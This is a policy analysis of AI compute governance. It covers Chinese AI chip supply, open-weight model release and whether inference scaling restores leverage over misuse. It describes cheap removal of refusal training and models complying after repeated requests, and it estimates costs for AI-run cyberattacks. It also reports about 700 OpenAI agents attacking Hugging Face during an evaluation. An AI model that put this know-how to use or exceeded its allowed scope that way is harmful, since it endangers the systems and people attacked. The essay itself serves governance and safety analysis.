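Erich Grunewald forecast that Chinese companies would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, so his median is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. He expected 60% of the total to be legally imported H200s, 25% to be Huawei chips, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Huawei's Ascend chips made illegally by foreign factories. His forecast excludes rented chips.

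By May, Nvidia hadn't shipped China any of the H200s he expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Washington required buyers to use them only inside China, but Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware abroad. In December, Hindustan Times reported that China was still in effect blocking the chips and that a large stock was reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

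Huawei, however, seems to have done much better than he forecast. His figures imply about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, but Epoch AI estimates 880,000, from 1.5 million chips. So his total could still be about right, even though he misjudged where the chips would come from.

Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so much of its output depends on workarounds. Epoch thinks half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower type of memory. These chips are designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt, so they are less useful for training. About another third rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, which leaves only about 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

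Huawei's total is still less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

### What satellites show at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a single site using these chips, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

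Epoch used satellite images to measure the site's cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and estimated the site's electrical power from that. It then estimated which chips Huawei had available to install. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch also checked its power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup generators, but satellite images can't show the chips.

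If all of Horinger's chips ran together at 40% utilisation, they would take about six months to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in several AI laws. At 20% they would take a year. The site should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and a sister campus at Wuhu is due to have about 151,000 by the end of 2027.

### Which models did developers train on Chinese chips?

The claim that a model was "trained on Chinese chips" can refer to very different amounts of work. Pre-training teaches a model general patterns from an enormous collection of data, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and handle particular tasks. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that none of China's top models was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips.

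Z.ai said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, from start to finish on Huawei chips. But the model's main part, with 9 billion weights, started from an earlier language model, GLM-4-9B, according to Z.ai's description, so the claim doesn't show that the language model was pre-trained on Huawei chips. An image generator is also far less relevant to biological or cyber misuse than a frontier language model.

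**The GLM-5 family.** Some reports said that Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on Huawei chips. Z.ai's launch material described adapting the model to run on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which is inference, not training. Shen's article came out four months after the release, so it counts against the claim that GLM-5 was trained on Huawei chips. Z.ai has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025 and has an obvious interest in showing that it can manage without American chips.

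Huawei and three research institutes in Shenzhen used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, updating all 1.6 trillion of its weights, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The claim comes from a Shenzhen government social media post that doesn't list DeepSeek among the participants. A thousand of these chips equal only about 760 H100s, so this was a demonstration on a small cluster.

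Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained **LongCat**, a model with a trillion weights, on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If true, this is the most significant of the claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports it and examines whether it is technically plausible. If the claim covers pre-training and someone outside Meituan confirms it, Chinese chips will have passed a much harder test than the Shenzhen one.

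The number of operations needed for training doesn't make Meituan's claim implausible. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token of text. Z.ai says GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If Meituan's chips were as fast as the 910C and ran at only 20% utilisation, 50,000 of them could do that much work in under two weeks.

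Making thousands of Chinese chips work together reliably seems to be the harder problem. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. Over 90% of the 130 language models it examined from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

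Claims about post-training may become more significant, though. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training's share would rise from about 5% to 55%. If Chinese developers are making the same shift, a cluster that is good only at post-training could handle much of the computation needed to build a frontier model.

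### How small a share is enough?

The world had at least 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Five per cent of that is 750,000, or one million using Epoch's later total of 20 million for the end of 2025.

Now suppose a developer wants to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days:

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster has to complete about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second.
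2. At 40% utilisation, its peak speed has to be two and a half times that, or about 1.45 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
3. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the run needs about 146,000 of them.

The run would therefore need less than a fifth of the 750,000. A country with 5% of the world's chips could do several such runs at once if its chips were good enough, close enough together and available.

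Lower chip quality makes the requirement much larger. A cluster of Ascend 910Cs running at only 20% utilisation would need the equivalent of about 292,000 H100s, or about 385,000 910Cs. That is more than half of the roughly 650,000 that China had acquired by the end of 2025.

Competition also divides the chips among companies. Suppose six Chinese companies shared the 750,000 equally and each used half of its chips to serve customers. Each would have 62,500 for training, so the run would take about 234 days on H100s. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that Chinese companies would have to concentrate their computing power more than any American lab does, which is difficult when they compete so hard. Beijing could perhaps order them to pool it, but they would still have to connect the chips.

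ChinaTalk estimates that all of China's AI training needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than this one run requires, which suggests how much these limits may matter. But that figure is an estimate of the training Chinese companies probably do, not the most they could do.

### A range for 2027 to 2029

China's share depends on both its own output and growth elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the world total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. The table assumes that annual sales then grow by a factor of 2 to 2.5 a year.

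| End of year | World total (million H100-equivalents) | Chinese-designed chips (million H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| 2027 | 110–125 | 3–5 | 2–4% |
| 2028 | 230–310 | 4–10 | 1–4% |
| 2029 | 470–780 | 7–20 | 1–4% |

In the low case, Chinese designers produce about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and twice that in 2029. This roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei could make around 1 million in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In the high case, they produce 5 million in 2028 and 10 million in 2029, because memory production improves quickly and designers keep finding substitutes. Even under Epoch's optimistic assumptions, Huawei would make only 12–18 million in 2030.

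China's own chips will therefore probably provide 1–4% of the world's AI computing power from 2027 to 2029. Their share of frontier training is probably lower, since Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for that work. If American chips are included, China's share in 2027 would be 7–8%, based on IFP's figure of 8.8 million, or about 5% if the Remote Access Rule eliminated all foreign rentals. By 2029 this wider share could be between about 2% and 10%, with the high end likely only if the US allows large sales or rentals again.

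Chinese chips can support more dangerous models even if their share falls. In the low case, the chips that Chinese designers make in 2028 alone could carry out four training runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at once, even at 20% utilisation. A run ten times larger would need about twice that year's output. Because pathogens don't get harder to make as American models improve, China may have too few chips to keep up with the largest American models but enough to train a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

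Memory supply could change the range most in the next two years. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can use only about a fifth of the HBM3 it produces because of manufacturing problems, according to Hindustan Times. Raising that to two-fifths would double its usable supply without new factories. Smuggled memory could also raise Huawei's output, but Epoch estimates that output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers could provide in 2028.

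Foundry yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, matters less than memory supply for now. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate of 26% for advanced chips at SMIC, China's main foundry, compared with 90% at TSMC. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that Huawei could get millions of processors a month from at most 20,000 wafers, while SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Extra processors are of little use without memory. Epoch expects the bottleneck to start shifting towards chip performance by 2028, and better yields would then let Huawei use larger processors.

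Licensing US chips for export to China could have a faster effect. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That is more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026. But both governments would have to allow the shipments, and Washington could attach conditions to them that it can't attach to Huawei's Ascend chips.

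Enforcement affects a large part of China's current supply, since IFP attributes nearly a quarter of it to rentals abroad and another fifth to smuggling. Tencent has already warned that training of its Hunyuan models will slow. An analyst told Hindustan Times that middlemen might still rent capacity for Chinese developers in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. If they can't, China will have less computing power in total, but more of its frontier training will probably move to chips that no American licence covers.

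## What happens to the leverage once model weights exist?

A developer needs thousands of chips for weeks or months to train a frontier model, but anyone who has the weights can run a copy on a handful. Once a copy is on someone else's computer, nobody can recall it. Amazon could stop Cedar's training run by withholding chips, but it couldn't stop thousands of strangers who each need only one server. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that if dangerous AI systems already exist, governance has to focus on inference, and controls on training become less relevant.

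### Ten thousand chips to train, eight to run

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, shows how large the difference is. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists the model at 744 billion weights and offers it at one or two bytes per weight. The one-byte version takes up about 744 GB. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 GB of memory (141 GB each), so it can hold the whole model.

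The remaining 384 GB is for the conversations in progress. APXML's *GLM-5.2*, a page of hardware estimates, allows about 29 GB for 8,000 tokens of text, so about a dozen conversations of that length would fit at once. Using SemiAnalysis's count of 753 billion weights in the downloadable files would add only 9 GB to the model's size.

The one-byte version doesn't seem noticeably worse than the two-byte version, which would need 16 H200s. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the one-byte version for its tests and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Z.ai also appears to serve this version to its own customers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

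Training the model took far more hardware than running it does. Z.ai's figures imply that pre-training GLM-5, an earlier model of the same size, took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 20 days to do that and cost nearly $10 million at $2 per chip-hour. If each of the newer H200s costs $4 an hour, the server that runs the finished model would cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 a month. National Law Review calculates that exceeding the Remote Access Rule's limit takes 95 such servers.

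Smaller models don't need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capability index in February 2026, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model the previous August. Stored at half a byte per weight, which reduces quality somewhat, a model of that size takes up 17.5 GB and fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory.

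### Held, stolen or published

A government can still cut off access to a model while its developer holds the only copies of the weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. A similar order couldn't have had the same effect on GLM-5.2, whose weights Z.ai published four days later.

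If the weights are stolen, control of chips may still provide some leverage. A thief who wants to keep the model to himself has to find somewhere to run it, and a cloud provider that discovered the stolen model could shut it down. But the provider would struggle to distinguish the thief from ordinary customers who also rent eight chips. A government that stole the weights could run them on its own chips.

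The thief might also publish the stolen weights. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within two weeks someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them.

Preventing theft of the weights therefore matters more than any control afterwards. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong security around weights so that reckless people can't steal and use unsafe models. A compute provider can help by limiting outgoing traffic, because weights are much larger than text. If Amazon capped traffic at 1% above the 2 MB a second that ten thousand conversations need, a thief would need more than a year to send 744 GB through the spare capacity. The cap wouldn't stop an employee who carried the weights out on a disk, or someone who copied them during training, when large files have to move.

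A developer that publishes a model's weights deliberately gives up control of it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies, or withdraw the model. A provider can still refuse to host a published model for the public, which makes casual misuse less convenient, but it can't stop a capable attacker from running a private copy.

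### How well do safeguards survive release?

Refusal training is part of the model weights, unlike classifiers and account checks, but UK AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily.

Removing refusal training from open-weight models has been cheap for years. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues did it to several Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 on a single graphics chip. Larger models need more hardware, but removing their refusal training still takes very little computing compared with the original training. By contrast, FAR.AI's testers found no attack costing less than $14,000 that worked as broadly on the best-protected closed models. Developers of closed models can also fix a weakness once they learn about it, while a modified copy of an open-weight model keeps working.

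Attackers may not need to modify the model. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a cyber task but complied after a few more attempts. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to attack a system. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models.

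CAISI left the models' refusal training in place, so these results understate how much help a determined person could get. The test measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the biological answers were correct or useful.

Criminals already use open-weight models. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The same month, Epoch AI reported that in an experiment, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had turned the code for security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers sometimes publish this code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw.

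Safeguards on published models may still stop people who lack the skill to modify the models, but one skilled person can modify a model and share the modified version with everyone else.

### Does filtering the training data last longer?

If a model never learned dangerous material, an attacker can't get that material out by removing the model's refusals. The best-known experiment on this is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on dangerous biology and some without it, and then tried to teach the missing material to the models that hadn't seen it.

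The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That was more than ten times better than earlier methods applied after the main training, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

However, the attack needed little hardware. Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one H100 could perform in about nine hours at 40% utilisation. An attacker would also have to find and prepare the right texts, which probably takes more effort than renting the chip. So filtering makes misuse harder for amateurs, but it may not stop a well-funded group that has the expertise and the texts. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Nobody has published the same test on a model as large as GLM-5.2.

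Filtering training data should be harder for cyber misuse than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on making biological viruses more dangerous without making the model a worse programmer. But finding a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as writing the program, so a filter strict enough to prevent attacks might weaken the programming skill that most customers pay for.

Some Chinese developers are trying to limit their models' offensive cyber abilities anyway. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are weaker at cyber offence and better at defence. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing material on cyber offence from the training data was a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect". Outsiders need to test the developers' claims, because a model that scores worse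 on a standard test may recover much of the ability after further training.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
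| CAISI, July | Cyber capability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| UK AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber capability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

UK AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch used a different method for its October figure, which therefore doesn't necessarily show that the gap has widened again.

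The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, it cautions that private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open models in a degraded form. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated the open models.

An average lag can also hide differences in what a model can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in July's joint US–UK assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about half. On a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten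 attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access.

The lag is roughly how long safeguards on closed models can keep a new capability away from people who would misuse it. UK AISI also sees this period as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws first. A few months could be very useful for repairing software, but much less useful against a pathogen, because developing a vaccine and vaccinating a population usually takes longer.

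### Thresholds that miss the open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models also need much less compute than the largest training runs suggest. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times the 5.8 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. Epoch calls its Grok figure speculative, and Moonshot may have needed less compute partly because it could use techniques and data that other developers had already paid to create.

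At 40% utilisation, 2,000 H100s could perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in about 12 weeks. Both triggers in the model condition are set at 10²⁶ operations, so by these estimates Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 would need no certificate. They would also fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

The regulator could lower the thresholds, but a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover many more developers, most of them with models that pose little danger. It could also use its power to name individual models. That would work for a hosted service, but by the time the regulator had tested a published model and named it, people would already have copies.

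### What could a condition at training still control?

Supporters of compute controls can reply that the compute provider has its leverage before the weights exist and should use it then to set conditions on what happens to them afterwards. In return for supplying compute, the provider could require the developer to guard the weights, get approval before publishing them, or filter the training data. These three requirements would have very different effects on a developer that plans to publish its weights.

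| Requirement | Developer that keeps its weights | Developer that means to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights | Applies for as long as the model is in use | Ends on the day of release |
| Get approval before publishing | Changes little | Effective if the weights can't leave before approval; otherwise only a threat of later punishment |
| Filter the training data | Adds to the other safeguards | Partly survives release, but is hard to verify |

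A developer that plans to publish its weights still has reason to guard them until release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with the model before publishing the weights in August. A theft during those weeks would have defeated the purpose of the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But two weeks is very little time for the owners of vulnerable software to install fixes, and Epoch's Firefox experiment came after the partners' review.

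A rule on publishing weights would control the step that matters most. Suppose Cedar trains a model on Amazon's machines and plans to publish the weights. The training certificate could require the finished weights to stay on those machines until an evaluator has tested the model as an attacker would run it, with no classifier and with the refusals removed. Amazon could enforce this by limiting outgoing traffic, without looking at the weights. If the model failed the test, Cedar could still offer access to it with safeguards, without publishing the weights.

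Cedar would have reason to object, because it couldn't move its own model to a cheaper provider. To address this, the rule could allow an encrypted transfer to another provider in the scheme. If Cedar could instead take the weights freely after training, Amazon would have little leverage left except refusing to rent it chips for the next model. That threat might deter a company that trains a new model every few months, but a developer that already had the model it wanted, or could get chips elsewhere, would lose much less.

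DeepSeek's own policy, which it published on 3 December 2026, includes part of this test. The company says it will test every model it plans to publish without the safeguards of its hosted service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. What happens next depends on how the model compares with others:

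- If it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in a risk area, DeepSeek can publish it after the applicable safety tests.
- If it matches or beats that model but not the closed frontier, it needs further analysis, strict mitigations and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- If it reaches the closed frontier, the tests must also show a sufficient safety margin before DeepSeek can publish it.

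Comparing a new model with those already available makes some sense, because publishing a weaker model gives attackers little they don't already have. But the standard loosens whenever any company publishes a stronger model. The committee is also made up of people from DeepSeek's own teams and brings in outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary. Liu notes that it is still unclear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

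Of the three requirements, only the data requirement has an effect that stays in the weights after release. A regulator relying on it would need to inspect the filter and test whether an evaluator could teach the finished model the material that was filtered out. This may be worth the trouble for biology, but a condition that relied on it for cyber misuse would be hard to justify without better evidence.

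### Who could stop a developer from publishing?

Restricting the publication of model weights has drawbacks. UK AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires access to the weights. Defenders can also use open-weight models. eWeek reports that Z.ai, when it announced GLM-5.3, documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

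In the United States, requiring approval before publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. A ban on all large open-weight models would be harder to defend in court than a narrow rule with published criteria and a quick appeal.

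Even a lawful American rule would mostly not reach the developers of today's leading open-weight models, since the strongest in these tests came from China. The US government could require developers to get approval before publishing model weights as a condition of using American chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. But a Chinese developer could then publish only the models it trained on Huawei chips and keep the weights of those it trained on American chips private.

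Beijing has more direct power over these developers than any chip supplier does. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and the draft could also restrict overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba has since released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. But in July, President Xi had called for more openness in a speech that also stressed security and control. In August, Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government hadn't decided how to balance these goals.

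## Does the growing use of inference compute restore the leverage?

Anyone can copy a published model, but every copy needs chips to run. Many recent models also do better when they use more computation on a request, for example by reasoning at length or trying several approaches. If a dangerous task needs a lot of this computation, whoever controls the chips keeps some leverage over people who already have the weights. This seems to apply to large cyberattacks that last for days, but not to someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

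### When the weights aren't enough

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the argument in his essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). He restated it more cautiously eight months later in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

Suppose developers stop training much bigger models and instead use 100 times as much computation to answer each request. The same chips could then handle only a hundredth as many requests. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay to run the model, and at commercial scale, running it would be most of the total cost. Stolen or published weights would therefore be worth less to anyone without many chips.

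The other half of the argument weakens regulators' position, because rules based on training compute would miss more models. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more inference helps about as much as five times more training compute (10^0.7). Using 10,000 times more inference would then help about as much as 630 times more training compute. With that much extra inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations could perform almost like one trained with 10²⁷, but only the second would need a certificate under the model condition.

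Ord also gives two reasons why control of chips may not help much. First, inference doesn't need one huge data centre, so more companies can supply it, and he expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective. Second, someone who steals a model and wants only a few answers, such as information about a biological weapon, can afford to spend heavily on each one, so more models would be good enough to help.

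### Inference inside training

Developers also use inference to make better models, as in the reinforcement learning described earlier. They can use a lot of inference compute to get the best answers from an older model, train a new model to match those answers with less compute, and then repeat the process with the new model.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned this way. It played itself in batches of 25,000 games, searching many moves ahead, and then trained on the results of the search. The final version played at about the level of a human professional even without searching. Ord thinks it's unclear whether language models could improve as far by this method.

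Using inference during training has nearly the opposite effect on leverage. The developer needs more chips before release, so a compute provider has more to withhold, and the extra operations count towards training thresholds. But the new abilities end up in the weights, which makes a copy more valuable and cheaper to use. Ord reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only once a model is on the market, which he says would let a company greatly improve its models without outsiders knowing.

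SemiAnalysis estimated a shift towards post-training, which suggests that much of the recent growth has gone into training. That gives some reason to doubt that weights will lose much of their value.

### How far can inference replace training?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests Ord's argument against public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but the conclusions are his own.

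He looked at how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. Cutting training compute by a factor of ten therefore cost about 14 times as much inference. (He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but his token counts imply 14.)

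At that rate, making up for a thousandfold difference in training compute would take about 3,000 times more inference, less than the 10,000 times in Ord's example. The stronger evidence against Ord is that scores eventually stopped improving with extra tokens in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that training thresholds are still useful, although newer models can usually benefit from more tokens before their scores level off.

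His data have important gaps. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and tasks with answers that are easy to check. He also left out repeated sampling, in which someone runs a model many times and keeps the best result. An attacker could do this whenever it's easy to tell whether an attempt worked.

Caparelli Piochi is more pessimistic about training thresholds in *The Inference Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The paper's poster supports this view with examples and reports no new measurements. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But o1 also reasons at length, and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute was used to train it, so the match doesn't show that inference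 made up for a lack of training.

The poster argues more convincingly that a safety test with a small token limit may reveal little about what the same model can do with a larger one. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget they will allow, evaluators to test at that budget, and companies to log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The first proposal assumes that a provider controls the machines. For open-weight models, the poster proposes only disclosure in the model's documentation, which wouldn't stop a user from running the model with a larger budget.

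AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate on cyber tests by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. Five more doublings, to 1.6 billion tokens, would bring the rate to about 57% if the trend continued. At GLM-5.2's prices, each attempt would then cost only about $740.

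The trend doesn't always continue. In UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder. An attacker with a weaker model may therefore be unable to gain the missing ability, however much compute they buy. A test that stops at 100 million tokens may also underestimate what a stronger model can do.

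### How much inference does misuse need?

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical token limits of 16,000 for a health question and 64,000 for a question from a very difficult expert exam. In the table, these limits stand in for those on dangerous biology questions. The two middle rows come from AISI's cyber tests, and the last is an extrapolation.

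| Kind of misuse | Tokens | Approximate cost | Time on one eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to a biology question | 16,000–64,000 | 1–3 cents | 2–7 seconds |
| One attempt at a specific hacking task | Up to 50 million | $10 on average, under $60 at most | Up to 1.6 hours |
| One attempt to take over a small company network | Up to 100 million | $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 | About 3.2 hours |
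| 700 agents attacking for six days | About 1 trillion | $460,000 at GLM-5.2's price | About 32,000 hours |

The server times assume that the attacker runs DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia B200 chips. For the attack on a company network, the calculation goes like this:

1. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt. Each chip needs about 2.17 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's overhead.
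2. One chip therefore handles about 1,085 tokens a second, and a server with eight chips about 8,700.
3. At that speed, 100 million tokens take about 11,500 seconds, or 3.2 hours.
4. The attack itself would last longer, because the agent has to wait for its tools and for the network. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites an AISI paper in which the best Opus 4.6 run took around 10 hours. If DeepSeek's model took as long, the attack would use about a third of the server, which could run three attacks at once.

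This estimate is rough because the speed that Shan and colleagues report may not include the tokens a model reads, and long conversations slow a server down. Even if each server were ten times slower, the attack would need only about three servers for ten hours.

A successful attack costs more than a single attempt because some attempts fail, but the cost is still low. In later tests by UK AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in six of ten attempts. Bowley puts its price per token at five times that of Opus 4.6, so a full run would cost about $425 and each success about $700 on average. An open-weight model that reached the same level might be far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and the equivalent of 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

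The last row of the table is based on an incident in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, over six days during a hacking evaluation (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes METR's investigation). If every agent ran continuously and used as many tokens an hour as agents did in the company-network test, together they would have needed about 220 servers, or 1,800 B200 chips. That is more than five times the number of chips that triggers the Remote Access Rule.

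Control of chips gives real leverage at this scale. Few attackers own 220 servers, and someone who rents that many has to deal with a provider. The attacker could spread the work over many providers, or use 22 servers for two months, but a slower attack gives defenders more time to notice it.

The growing use of inference compute doesn't restore leverage over someone who wants only a few answers about a pathogen, because those answers take too little computation. A thousand questions at 16,000 tokens each would take one server about half an hour. Extra inference may also improve a weak model's answers less on this subject, since Ord expects it to help most when someone can check the result objectively. A computer can test whether a software exploit works, but checking a method for making a virus takes a laboratory.

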